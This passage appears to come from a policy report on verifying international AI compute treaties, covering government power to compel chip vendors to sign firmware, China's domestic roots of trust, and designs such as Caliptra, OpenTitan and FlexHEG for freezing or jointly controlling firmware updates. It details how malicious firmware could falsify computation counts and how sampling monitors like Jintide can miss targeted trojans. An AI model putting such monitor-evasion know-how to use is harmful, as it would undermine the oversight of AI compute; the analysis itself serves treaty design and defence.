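The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled NVIDIA's staff telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

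Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason for some caution about his account, but it is plausible because NVIDIA has since announced that it will require location-capable monitoring software for many of its foreign customers. If Foster is right, the obstacle to adding new functions to GPUs already in use is NVIDIA's unwillingness, which a law could override. He also plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and have to prove they had one before connecting.

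### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, at very short notice, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

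The episode shows that officials can apply a broad existing power in a way that few companies had planned for. It did not test whether Commerce could compel a signature, because withdrawing a model is different from signing false firmware. Export controls are also better suited to blocking activity than to making companies build something. Applied to firmware, they could stop a vendor from sending security fixes to a foreign host. Another measure in the defence bill takes a similar approach to chip-making machines, requiring companies to get US permission before they service restricted equipment in China. A host that depends on a US vendor should plan for a sudden loss of legitimate updates as well as for a malicious one.

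OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model in the same period because the government asked it to. An outsider would have seen much the same result from this request as from the order to Anthropic, but only the order involved a legal power that anyone could look up.

### What a treaty partner can rule out

The evidence falls into three kinds, and reports about backdoors often mix them up.

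**Documented orders** are the strongest evidence but the rarest. The 2016 order to Apple sought a signed, targeted update, the Lavabit order obtained keys, and the British notice demanded continued access to data. No public record shows a government ordering a chip vendor to sign firmware that falsifies or leaks a device's reports. That is weak evidence that no such order exists, because all four countries can forbid a vendor to disclose one. The British government refused to confirm its notice even after newspapers had been discussing it for almost two years.

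**Legal possibility** exists in all four countries, though it is weakest in the United States for updates that make a device report false results. This is the only one of the three that a treaty can narrow. Each state could pass a law that exempts verification devices from its surveillance and assistance powers, voids any order to tamper with them, and protects employees who report such an order. A treaty partner could check that law for exceptions. If it found none and trusted that no secret rule overrode the law, it could rule out a lawful order, but not an unlawful one.

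**Informal cooperation** needs no legal power. The clearest case is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought in 1970. According to a 2020 investigation by the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF, the company sold rigged machines to more than 100 countries over several decades. Buyers would not have discovered this risk by studying Swiss law.

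NVIDIA's links to the US government are public and much more ordinary. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that President Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. None of this concerned firmware. But officials with that kind of access could easily ask the company to sign an update as a favour, and a treaty partner would have no way of knowing whether they had.

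A treaty partner therefore cannot rule out, by reading statutes or searching for past orders, that a government could make a vendor sign an update. It is safest to assume that any state can do this to a vendor within its reach. States can often reach vendors based in other countries, as Britain's notice to a US company shows, so the country column in the server inventory should also list every state where a vendor has staff who can sign code or a business too valuable to lose. Treaty partners should also ask the same four questions about Taiwan and South Korea, where some of the DGX B300's parts come from.

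The legal differences still help estimate how soon a secret order might become public. Apple and Yahoo could both challenge their governments' demands in court, and those cases created records that were eventually made public. A treaty partner should not expect even this delayed disclosure in China, and in every country disclosure may come years after the treaty has failed.

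## Replacing foreign roots of trust with domestic ones, as China has tried to do

A state that cannot rule out a secret order to a foreign vendor can try to stop depending on that vendor. China has been trying to do this for years, with its own security chips and cryptography and processors that combine American designs with Chinese parts.

### A Chinese alternative to the TPM

The TPM that records a server's start-up measurements follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889. China has a counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). Its interface standard, *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), relies on three Chinese algorithms. *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020) describes SM2 as a public-key scheme based on elliptic curves, SM3 as a hash function similar to the widely used SHA-256, and SM4 as a cipher similar to AES-128.

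A vendor that signs firmware with the Chinese algorithms hashes it with SM3 and signs the hash with SM2. China then no longer has to worry that a foreign agency knows of a weakness in the usual algorithms, but the same company can still hold the signing key. A chip that checks SM2 signatures against an American company's public key will still run whatever that company signs.

The Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) addresses the TPM's reliance on the BIOS for its measurements. It has its own processor, memory and firmware, and takes the measurements itself. According to *Trusted Platform Control Module*, part of the documentation for the Chinese open-source operating system openEuler, a TPCM can be a card, a chip or a block inside another chip, and it uses the TCM for its cryptography. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based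 on TPCM RoT* that ordinary computers need such a part because their basic design never included independent protection.

Huawei builds the TPCM into the BMC of its Kunpeng servers because the BMC starts first. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* explains that the module measures the BIOS and the bootloader before the main processor can run anything, and compares the results with its reference values. Once the server is running, software in the operating system sends the module further measurements. If a measurement does not match, the module can stop a program, switch off processor cores or restart the server.

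For a state that distrusts Intel's or AMD's firmware, this is an improvement. A tampered BIOS would no longer pass the check by reporting false contents, because a separate chip reads it before it runs. The checks on a running server are weaker because they depend on software that runs on the main processor, where a malicious microcode patch could falsify the data before it reaches the module.

The design also lets whoever signs the module's firmware approve bad code or shut the server down. And it puts the root of trust inside a BMC, a component with a poor security record, including at Huawei. Huawei reduces this risk by running the trusted functions on separate cores of a BMC chip it designed. Inspectors should still ask whether an update can change the code on those cores.

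Other Chinese companies have reason to build similar servers. The server maker Inspur and the processor designer Phytium helped Huawei draft the Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance's *基于BMC的TPCM技术规范*, a technical specification for TPCMs built into BMCs.

### What Chinese rules require

China sorts its information systems into five levels and sets security rules for each. Tencent Cloud's *Multi-Level Protection Scheme* (2025) traces the scheme to Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, as revised in October 2025. Regulators set out the detailed rules in three national standards released in May 2019, according to Inside Privacy. Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)* explains that level 3 applies to government, finance, healthcare, energy and critical infrastructure.

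Open Security Architecture lists "trusted verification" among the level 3 clauses. The clause is softer than its title suggests, because in the Chinese text an operator "may" use a root of trust to verify start-up code, system programs, important settings and applications. The clause does not name the TCM or the TPCM.

The rules on cryptography are firmer. Under *GB/T 28448-2019* (2019), the standard for assessors, even a level 2 system must use cryptographic products that the state cryptography authority has approved, and assessors check each product's test report or certificate. Operators have a commercial reason to comply, because failing certification can shut them out of public contracts, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

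Foreign designs are still available in China, however. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* describes a server that has no built-in TPM support in mainland China, where customers can add either a TCM or a TPM on a small card. An inspector therefore has to look at the board, because the rules alone do not establish which module a Chinese server contains.

### Hygon's AMD-derived processors

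A domestic security module does not control the main processor's microcode. Two Chinese projects tried to deal with that problem while still using American processor designs.

In 2016 AMD licensed its first-generation Zen design to joint ventures with Chinese partners in a $293 million deal. According to Cutress and Wilson, two ventures split the work. One, 51% owned by AMD, held the design and ordered the chips from GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer. The other, Hygon, which was 30% owned by AMD, proposed changes to the design, packaged the chips and sold them in China. AMD's engineers approved or rejected each change, and Hygon received the chip's floor plan but not its underlying design code.

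The first Hygon processors went on sale in 2018. Their version of AMD's virtual-machine encryption used SM2, SM3 and SM4 in place of the usual algorithms. Cutress and Wilson also found that several instructions ran more slowly than on AMD's own chips. They suspect that AMD had to supply altered microcode to satisfy US export rules, which would mean that the US government helped set the microcode's limits.

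In 2019 the United States put the partnership on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and AMD could no longer license new designs to it. Hygon kept developing the processors. heise online's *Hygon C86-5G* describes a company roadmap with a 128-core model.

Hygon distributes its own microcode patches for these processors, but it is not entirely clear who can sign them. *x86/microcode/hygon* (Pu), a change to the Linux kernel, gave the patches a separate file and described them as compatible with AMD's. That compatibility concerns how Linux loads the file, not whose key the chip accepts. The two companies' patches have since diverged further. *Fix microcode loading issue for Hygon processors* (liaoxuan, 2025) reported that Hygon's patches stopped loading after Linux developers changed how the kernel handles AMD's. *Add support for Hygon family 18h models 4h-8h* (Fu,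 2026) proposed microcode loading for newer Hygon models.

The only direct claim about keys comes from Architects' Tech Alliance's *How HaiGuang’s Self‑Developed Security Tech Neutralizes CVE‑2024‑56161 in AMD‑Like CPUs*, a summary of a Chinese trade article (HaiGuang is Hygon's Chinese name). It says Hygon put its own firmware-signing keys into its processors and avoided the EntrySign flaw by redesigning the signature check. The article reads like promotion and includes no test results. It also says Hygon has the design's full source code, which conflicts with Cutress and Wilson's account.

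Hygon is still the most likely signer, especially for recent models it developed without AMD. For the 2018 chips, an assessor should not rule out AMD. Those chips should also be treated as vulnerable to EntrySign until someone shows otherwise, since they derive from Zen 1, the oldest design the flaw affects. Hygon could settle who the signer is by letting inspectors compare the public key in its chips with AMD's.

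### Jintide's check on Intel processors

The Jintide project keeps Intel's processor and adds Chinese chips that check what it does. Intel, Tsinghua University and the Chinese chip company Montage Technology agreed in January 2016 to work together, according to *Intel and Tsinghua University to Co-Develop Semi-Custom Solutions for Servers* (Shilov, 2016).

In *Jintide*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) monitor a processor's behaviour because they believe nobody can prove a chip trustworthy by examining it. Their package contains a Xeon processor with up to 24 cores and two Chinese-designed chips. The first chip records the data that passes between the processor and other devices, while modified memory modules record everything the processor reads and writes. At intervals, the system captures about 100 microseconds of this activity, along with the processor's internal state at the start and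 end. The second chip then replays the instructions, following the definitions in Intel's manual, and reports any difference that could be harmful.

In one example, malicious microcode saves an encryption key in a hidden register, and an attacker's program later retrieves it. The replay has no hidden register, so it produces a different result, which exposes the theft.

Checking more often costs more performance. The table gives the measured slowdown and the chance that a single processor catches the trojan.

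| Time between checks | Slowdown | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.98% | 0.002% |
| 1 second | 8.16% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 seconds | 22.71% | 0.2% |

These chances fit a trojan that acts only once, for about as long as the recording lasts. If the recording lasts w, the trojan acts for d, and the checks come every T, the two overlap with probability

p = (w + d) / T = (100 + 100 microseconds) / 10 seconds = 0.002%.

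Liu and colleagues make up for these poor odds by using many machines. If the same trojan acts once on each of M processors, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^M.

With 300,000 processors and a check every 10 seconds, P is 99.8%. This is good protection against a backdoor in every Xeon sold to China, but much weaker protection against a targeted update. If the trojan acts once on each of ten servers, P falls to 0.02%.

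Jintide would have many more chances to catch a patch that falsifies a count of computation throughout a long training run. But a rigged random-number instruction could weaken a signing key in a single moment, and even a well-timed check would probably miss it. Intel's manual allows the instruction to return any number, so the replay has no correct value to compare it with.

The checker also seems to rely partly on the processor it checks. The presentation shows some of the checking software running on the Xeon itself, where malicious microcode might interfere with it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no general rule can detect every attack.

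Nothing suggests that Intel gave up the key that signs the Xeon's microcode, so an assessor should assume that Intel still signs it. The platform also uses an Intel chipset, so it probably contains a Management Engine. ServeTheHome's *Jintide Security Auditing Platform for Intel Xeon CPUs* fairly describes the product as a way of auditing Intel's processors. Montage's latest version uses Granite Rapids, the current generation of Xeon, according to Tom's Hardware.

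| | Hygon | Jintide |
|---|---|---|
| American contribution | The original Zen design, from AMD | The processor and chipset, from Intel |
| Chinese contribution | Cryptography, packaging and later models | Checking chips, memory modules and software |
| Likely signer of microcode | Hygon, though possibly AMD on the first models | Intel |
| What China gains | Probably control over updates | Some chance of noticing a bad update |

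Jintide may be the more useful model for treaties, because it lets one side check a processor that the other side's company controls. American inspectors could in principle put an American checker around a Chinese processor. But the host would have strong grounds to object, because a device that records everything entering and leaving memory could also copy model weights.

### The complaint about Intel

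On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a government security review of Intel's products. The association is an industry group backed by the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Bloomberg Law could not establish whether the regulator had endorsed the call (*China State-Linked Agency Calls for Probe of Intel Security*, 2024).

Geopolitechs (2024), in *China's cybersecurity association calls for national security investigation of Intel products*, lists five charges. The association accused Intel of:

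- repeated security flaws and slow fixes
- unreliable desktop processors, which crashed frequently
- insecure remote management through BMCs
- a backdoor in the Management Engine, with suspected NSA involvement
- harming China's interests, for example by avoiding suppliers from Xinjiang and supporting US chip restrictions.

The published evidence is stronger for the security flaws, which researchers had documented, and the crashes, which users had reported, than for the backdoor. To support the backdoor charge, the association cited the engine's known capabilities and its own suspicions about the NSA. Like earlier critics, it did not produce an Intel-signed image with a hidden function, so its complaint adds little to their case.

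Intel replied that it had always put safety and quality first and would clarify any concerns with the authorities. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNN, that several Chinese state-linked agencies had ordered Xeon processors for AI work that year. Those agencies either did not share the association's fears or had no good alternative.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a GPU it designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the regulator cited unnamed American experts who believed the chip could reveal its location and be disabled remotely. The regulator published no firmware, test results or technical analysis.

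NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in a blog post that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* interprets the post as also a reply to members of the U.S. Congress, since they were proposing to require location tracking. That reading explains why Reber spent so much of the post arguing against built-in controls that China had never asked for.

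NVIDIA's denial, like Intel's, is weak evidence. It also leaves out the most important risk for verification, which is that a chip could fit Reber's description and still accept a malicious update that NVIDIA signs next year. Reber presents timely patching as responsible computing, provided the user knows and consents, but that user would be the host, as with Intel's promise about end users.

The regulator's claim combined two questions that an assessor should separate: whether the H20 already contained a hidden tracker or shutdown function, and whether one could be added later. Nobody has published evidence that the chip already contained either. NVIDIA has since said that customers can verify a GPU's location with its monitoring software, so at least the worry that tracking could be added later was reasonable. CPO Magazine also cites the Snowden-era revelation that the US security company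 RSA took a $10 million contract to include an NSA-designed component in its products. That case makes it more plausible that an American vendor would cooperate with US intelligence, but it isn't evidence about the H20.

China then moved from asking questions to restricting purchases. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another NVIDIA chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete would have to remove foreign ones.

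In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell China a more powerful GPU, the H200. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials were refusing to admit it, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large companies. By December 2026 the US Congress was moving to block sales of Blackwell GPUs. An assessor should check both countries' current rules before assuming which chips a new Chinese data centre will contain.

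### Why China might be doing this

China could have security, industrial or bargaining motives, and the evidence suggests some of each.

The technical work is the best evidence that China has a security motive. Before the disputes over Intel and NVIDIA began, Chinese organisations were already developing one system that replays a Xeon's instructions and another that measures the BIOS before the processor starts. Neither would be much use to a government that only wanted leverage over Intel.

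China also has a clear industrial motive. Companies that sell Chinese security modules and servers helped write the specifications, and the rules on approved cryptography favour their products. Intel earned about a quarter of its revenue in China at the time of the complaint, and NVIDIA was earning billions of dollars a quarter from the H20, so Chinese competitors had much to gain.

Bargaining best explains the timing and wording of the complaints. Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024) describes the security review as a tool the regulator had already used to put political pressure on the ride-hailing company Didi and the US memory maker Micron. Micron failed its review in May 2023, and China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. The association's complaint about Xinjiang is unrelated to whether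 a processor is safe. The H20 summons came in the same month that Washington allowed sales of the chip to resume.

NVIDIA holds the signing key for its GPUs' firmware, so the regulator's complaint can describe a real capability even if it was made for leverage. The motive matters more to negotiators, who could learn something about it by offering Chinese experts a proper review of the firmware. A government worried mainly about security would have good reason to accept, while one that wanted trade concessions might lose interest. A refusal could also mean that the government thought the review inadequate.

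### What domestic control does to the other side

If Hygon signs the processor's microcode and Huawei signs the BMC's firmware, a Chinese host has much less reason to fear that an American company will leak its data or shut down its servers. But American inspectors in the same data centre are worse off, because most of the companies that could sign a false report would be Chinese, and Chinese law obliges them to help the intelligence services.

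The TPCM does not solve this problem for American inspectors. It could accurately report that the BIOS matches its reference value, but a Chinese company would have signed the module's firmware. According to openEuler's documentation, the reference values also come from a separate vendor's management centre. If that vendor is Chinese too, the inspectors learn very little from a pass about whether Chinese companies are helping the host.

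Western governments have made similar choices about Chinese equipment. The US telecoms regulator stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2022, and Britain has ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Geopolitechs compares China's security reviews with a 2023 US rule on technology supply chains, noting that the American rule targets "foreign adversaries" while the Chinese one names no country. The US government has not published a Huawei firmware image containing a deliberate backdoor either. Its case, like China's case against Intel and NVIDIA, rests largely on what a vendor could do and which government could force it to.

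If both countries finish replacing each other's equipment, every AI data centre will run firmware signed mainly by companies on the host's side. Each state would be safer from foreign leaks and shutdowns, but it could also falsify reports more easily, because it could get the signatures it needed at home.

China's domestic rules could also keep out the devices meant to verify a treaty. A monitoring device in a graded Chinese data centre would need cryptography to sign its reports, and under the assessors' standard, the cryptographic products it uses would probably need approval from the Chinese state. The United States would not want China's cryptography authority to decide alone which device may check Chinese compliance. A treaty should therefore exempt verification devices from this approval or have both states approve the same design.

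## Removing or freezing the vendor's power to update

Replacing a foreign vendor with a domestic one only changes which side can sign a malicious update. The parties could instead limit what anyone can change after an inspection. The table lists seven ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Option | What enforces it | Who could undo it | How an inspector confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
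| The vendor promises not to sign unapproved firmware | Courts and the vendor's reputation | The vendor, or a government with a secret order | Only indirectly, by checking later which firmware is running |
| Block delivery | Network filters, sealed ports, guards | Anyone who can reach an update port, including the host | Inspect the cabling, seals and transfer logs |
| Disable the component | A setting or fuse, or the part's absence | Whoever can change the setting; nobody if the part is missing | Look at the board and test that nothing responds |
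| Freeze one version | Write-protected memory, or a fixed hash of the approved firmware | Whoever can unlock the memory or replace the code that checks the hash | Read the memory and attempt an update |
| Revoke the vendor's key | Fuses, and the code that reads them | Whoever controls that code | Try firmware signed with the revoked key |
| Require the owner's signature too | The boot ROM and a stored owner key | The vendor, if it has an override; the vendor and owner together | Check the owner key in an attestation report, then try firmware without the owner's signature |
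| Put all code in ROM | The chip's circuits | Nobody without a new chip, unless the ROM accepts patches | Scan sample chips and look for a patch mechanism |

A contract might help a vendor refuse an informal request from officials, but it doesn't change the device. Blocking delivery of updates, for example by isolating a BMC's network, protects a host from a foreign vendor but does little for a verifier that distrusts the host. Disabling a component works best if the designer can leave it off the board. Disabling it through a setting is weaker, and the setting Intel made for a US government programme leaves part of the Management Engine running.

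The cleanest way to freeze a version is to remove the signature from the decision. The device accepts firmware F only if

H(F) = h₁,

where h₁ is the hash of the reviewed firmware, fixed in ROM or fuses. No signature can make different firmware pass, so it no longer matters who holds the signing key or whether someone can forge signatures. But the code that compares the hashes must also be in ROM, or the vendor could replace it. Reviewers would also have to check that the approved firmware never loads further code or accepts settings that change what it counts.

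### Revoking the designer's key

Baker and colleagues consider a chip designer that might abuse its power to sign updates, and conclude that "secure key revocation appears needed". They note that many cryptographic systems already have this function, so that a stolen key doesn't create a permanent weakness. Revocation works well against a thief, because the vendor can cancel the stolen key and sign with a spare. But a vendor that abuses its power could also use a spare to keep signing updates. The two open designs described below each have room for four of the vendor's keys of the most common type, so revoking one could leave three. Revoking all the vendor's keys would probably stop the device from starting, because it checks the vendor's signature at every start, and even the approved firmware needs that signature.

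Revoking a signing key restrains the vendor only if ROM or fixed circuitry enforces the revocation. Suppose the boot ROM checks the bootloader's signature, but only the bootloader consults the list of revoked keys. The vendor can use a revoked key to sign a new bootloader that ignores the list, and the ROM will accept it. Baker and colleagues warn that an open-source root of trust could be a decoy with no real control over the rest of the chip, so inspectors would have to examine how it is wired in.

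Revocation solves the problem of an untrusted designer only if someone else's key replaces the designer's. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, gives the example in its secure boot requirements of invalidating a supplier's keys and replacing them with a customer's. Inspectors could test such a change with a harmless firmware image that the vendor signs beforehand. The device should accept the image before the revocation and refuse it afterwards.

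### Caliptra's two signatures

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs, network cards and drives. It began at the Open Compute Project. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, now maintains it. CHIPS Alliance (2024) dates version 1.0 to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025. The specification has since reached version 2.1.

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the boot ROM checks two signatures on Caliptra's firmware. In simplified form, it requires

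Verify(vendor key, H(F), s₁) = true and Verify(owner key, H(F), s₂) = true.

The second check protects the owner only if the chip stores a hash of the owner's key. Chip makers can choose whether to provide a place to store it. Without a stored hash, Caliptra uses whichever owner key arrives with the firmware, so the vendor could create an owner key and supply both signatures. A verifier could notice this remotely, because the chip's certificate covers the owner key's hash and whether the chip has a fixed value for it. It also covers the state of debugging and anti-rollback.

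Inspectors should ask where the stored hash comes from. CHIPS Alliance's documentation for Caliptra's ROM lists the hash under a general register rather than the fuses, so another part of the chip may supply it. If an update could change that part, the vendor could substitute its own key.

Newer versions of Caliptra also let a chip change owners, following a specification by Hillier and Zhang, two NVIDIA engineers. An owner can install a key temporarily, so that the chip loses it when the power goes off, or lock it in place. A temporary key is a poor safeguard in a treaty because the host controls the power. The vendor can remove even a locked key with a signed override. The override helps an owner who has lost the unlocking key, and CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* lists it among Caliptra's recovery features. Vendors may let owners switch the override off, and a treaty should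 require vendors to do so.

Firmware updates can also carry ownership changes. CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* describes an optional header used to request that the chip lock, unlock or change the owner key during an update. Reviewers should look for this header in every firmware image.

The word "owner" can mislead in a treaty, because the host owns the servers. If the host also holds the owner key, it and a friendly vendor can produce both signatures. The verifier gains protection only if it holds the owner key or shares control of it.

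Caliptra also partly protects against a vendor that keeps copies of its chips' secrets. The owner can add fresh random data to two slots of one-time fuses, and the chip then derives a new identity key from that data and its factory secret. Someone who copied only the factory secret cannot calculate the new key. But they could still impersonate the chip while the owner is registering it, so inspectors from both sides should carry out the registration in person.

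The way the chip maker uses Caliptra determines what the owner's signature covers. In passive mode, Caliptra checks its own firmware and stores measurements of the chip's other firmware, so the owner's signature might not cover the code that runs AI work. In subsystem mode, Caliptra also authorises the other firmware.

No one can fully remove the vendor's authority from a finished Caliptra chip, because the ROM always requires the vendor's signature. If the owner key is locked and there is no override, the vendor cannot update the firmware alone, but it can still block every security fix by refusing to sign. CHIPS Alliance's specification does not list the products that contain Caliptra, so an assessor has to ask each chip's maker which version and options the chip has. Drives may be among the early products to include Caliptra, since Microsoft developed a storage-encryption feature of version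 2.1 with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

### OpenTitan's changeable owner

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. Google announced in February 2025 that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun producing OpenTitan chips, with Chromebook laptops as an early use. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the current process for Earl Grey, the project's standalone chip.

The design separates two roles. The "Silicon Creator" has its public keys in the chip from manufacture and keeps its role for the chip's life, while the "Silicon Owner" can change. At start-up, the ROM checks a second stage called ROM_EXT, which only the Creator can sign. ROM_EXT then checks the owner's bootloader. The ROM reads each Creator key's status from one-time programmable memory and refuses revoked keys, so an update cannot bypass revocation.

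To transfer a chip, the current owner signs an unlock command that includes a random number from the chip. The next owner installs its own keys and firmware. If that firmware starts correctly, the next owner signs a second command that completes the transfer. A draft specification from OpenTitan also lets an owner choose a mode in which the unlocking key cannot be used to transfer the chip to anyone else.

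OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* states that the Creator can endorse a new owner but cannot unlock a chip that already has one. ROM_EXT enforces this limit, but the vendor, as Creator, can update ROM_EXT and could therefore sign a version that ignores the owner's lock. It could also target a particular chip, because its signature can cover that chip's identity. Chips with a permanently fixed owner have the same weakness, because they store the owner's keys in ROM_EXT.

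A verifier may still notice the change. OpenTitan derives some of the chip's attestation keys from a measurement of ROM_EXT, so a new version should produce different keys.

Nobody can remove the Creator's authority from a finished chip, but the treaty parties could take the Creator's role themselves. OpenTitan's design is public and allows the same entity to be both Creator and owner. States that order new chips could have the manufacturer install treaty keys in the Creator's slots, so that no company can sign updates. They would still need to examine sample chips to check that the manufacturer followed the design.

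### ROM that can still change

Code in ROM may still be patchable, so the label needs checking. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a version of OpenTitan for use inside larger chips. It has a base ROM that nobody can patch and a second ROM that can accept patches through fuses. The hardware must support patches in at least 32 places, and a patch can redirect the processor to longer replacement code. The Creator signs the patches and can supply them after sale, though OpenTitan intends this only for rare emergencies.

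An inspector who compared only the second ROM's circuits with the design would miss such a patch. The inspector also has to read the patch fuses and confirm that nobody can use the blank ones later.

### What permanence costs

Freezing firmware has become riskier as AI has made flaws easier to find. The number of software vulnerabilities recorded each year keeps rising, and Moore's month-long search of BMC firmware with AI models produced 123 findings. A rival state could spend years studying the one version that every treaty device runs, so the small share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is a poor guide to the risk for these devices.

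Moving all code into ROM also makes its flaws permanent. Baker and colleagues cite a flaw in Apple's boot ROM that no update could repair, and Intel's Management Engine had one too. Fixing such a flaw means replacing the hardware. If a treaty used 10,000 ROM-only monitors and inspectors could replace 50 a day, the last flawed monitor would stay in service for 200 days.

Hardware that can't be changed can also make a mistake outside the code permanent, as leaked keys for Intel's Boot Guard show. The computer maker burns a hash into the hardware that determines which key can approve the first BIOS code, and Matrosov and Pagani explain that nobody can change the hash afterwards. Anyone who gets the matching private key can therefore sign BIOS code that an affected machine will always accept. The 2022 leak of Intel, Insyde and Lenovo firmware was the first of several. In 2023 a ransomware group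 took 1.5 terabytes of data, including more private keys, from the computer maker MSI. In 2025 a firmware update package from Clevo, another computer maker, turned out to contain Boot Guard private keys.

The PKFail test keys were easier to fix because computer makers could replace them through firmware updates. Matrosov and Pagani found non-production keys in 10% of about 80,000 firmware images, but in 2025 they had detected almost no vulnerable firmware by October. Treaty devices with fused key hashes should therefore have spare keys from the start. Caliptra lets owners do this, because its stored hash can cover a list of keys.

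### How anti-rollback can lock in a bad version

Anti-rollback, which blocks firmware with a version number below the device's counter, can also keep a faulty update in place. Suppose the parties have reviewed version 7 of a monitor's firmware and then install version 8 to fix a security hole, which moves the counter to 8. They later discover that version 8 undercounts training runs, but the device rejects version 7. Someone with a valid signing key has to sign either the old code under a higher version number or a repaired version of the new code. If the parties have already revoked the only key, they are left with the faulty version.

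Counters can also run out. Caliptra's specification only requires a counter to support 64 values. A vendor could sign firmware with the highest number. Once the counter reached that number, every later version would have to use it too, and anti-rollback could no longer distinguish between them.

It is safer to install an update and advance the anti-rollback counter only after both sides have tested the new version. The host could return to the old, flawed version during the trial, so the verifier should use attestation to check which version is running.

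A change of owner can undo the protection. Under Hillier and Zhang's specification, a transfer resets the minimum version to the vendor's baseline, which may allow old firmware with known flaws. Inspectors should treat every transfer as a new installation.

### Choosing by type of device

Permanent code makes sense for a small monitor that only counts computation, because the code can be short enough for both sides to review completely. It is less suited to a network tap, whose software would probably need to change as AI workloads do. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on the connections between servers might handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to sample or analyse the traffic as it arrives.

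AI accelerators have far more code than either device and need frequent fixes, so freezing that code for years is unrealistic. For accelerators already in use, the parties may have to rely on contracts, control over delivery and a list of approved versions. They should then give more weight to separate monitoring devices than to the accelerators' own reports.

| Device | Best option | Response to a new flaw | What the vendor can still do |
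|---|---|---|---|
| Small single-purpose monitor | All code in ROM, or one approved hash in ROM, with no update key | Replace the device | Nothing through updates; flaws or hidden functions from manufacture remain |
| Network tap | Boot code in ROM, with updatable firmware that needs signatures from both sides of the treaty | Review and sign a fix, and move the anti-rollback counter after a trial | Nothing through updates if it holds no key, though it may still write the code |
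| AI accelerator | The vendor's signature plus an owner key that the verifier controls or shares, with the vendor's override off | Review the vendor's fix quickly and approve it | Refuse to sign fixes, hide functions in approved firmware, or certify a false device |

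## Putting update signing under joint control

A shared owner key gives the verifier some control over a chip, but the vendor keeps some too. Three papers from April 2025 on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) go further and describe devices that no single company or state could update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small open-source "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going into and out of the chip. This processor could report on what the chip has done, or block work that breaks agreed rules. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys.

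### The FlexHEG update rules

The appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out a basic arrangement:

- The public keys of a group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, go into the guarantee processor during assembly.
- Every approver has to sign each firmware update.
- Each update has a limited lifetime, such as three months. When it runs out, the device locks until someone installs a newer update.
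- A majority of the approvers can extend the lifetime of the current update.

With five approvers whose public keys are P₁ to P₅, the device accepts firmware F only if

Verify(Pᵢ, H(F), sᵢ) = true for every i from 1 to 5.

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a looser version that needs signatures from only k of n approvers. The device hashes the firmware, ignores unknown and repeated signers, and accepts the update once it counts k valid signatures. Replacing the whole system could require more signatures than changing a setting within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required, so reviewers should check every update for such changes.

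The appendix favours unanimity because it makes the rules hard to abuse for political ends. But the rules can then be only as strict as the approver least worried about AI risks will accept, and each extra approver slows decisions. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

A voting system would be faster, but the other states could outvote a major state that lacked enough votes to block an update. They could, for example, approve rules that slow down the type of chip it mainly uses. For an update that needs k of n votes, the appendix gives the blocking share as n − k votes, but a state needs n − k + 1. If an update needs three votes out of five, two refusals cannot block it. According to the appendix, major states would probably insist on a veto in practice.

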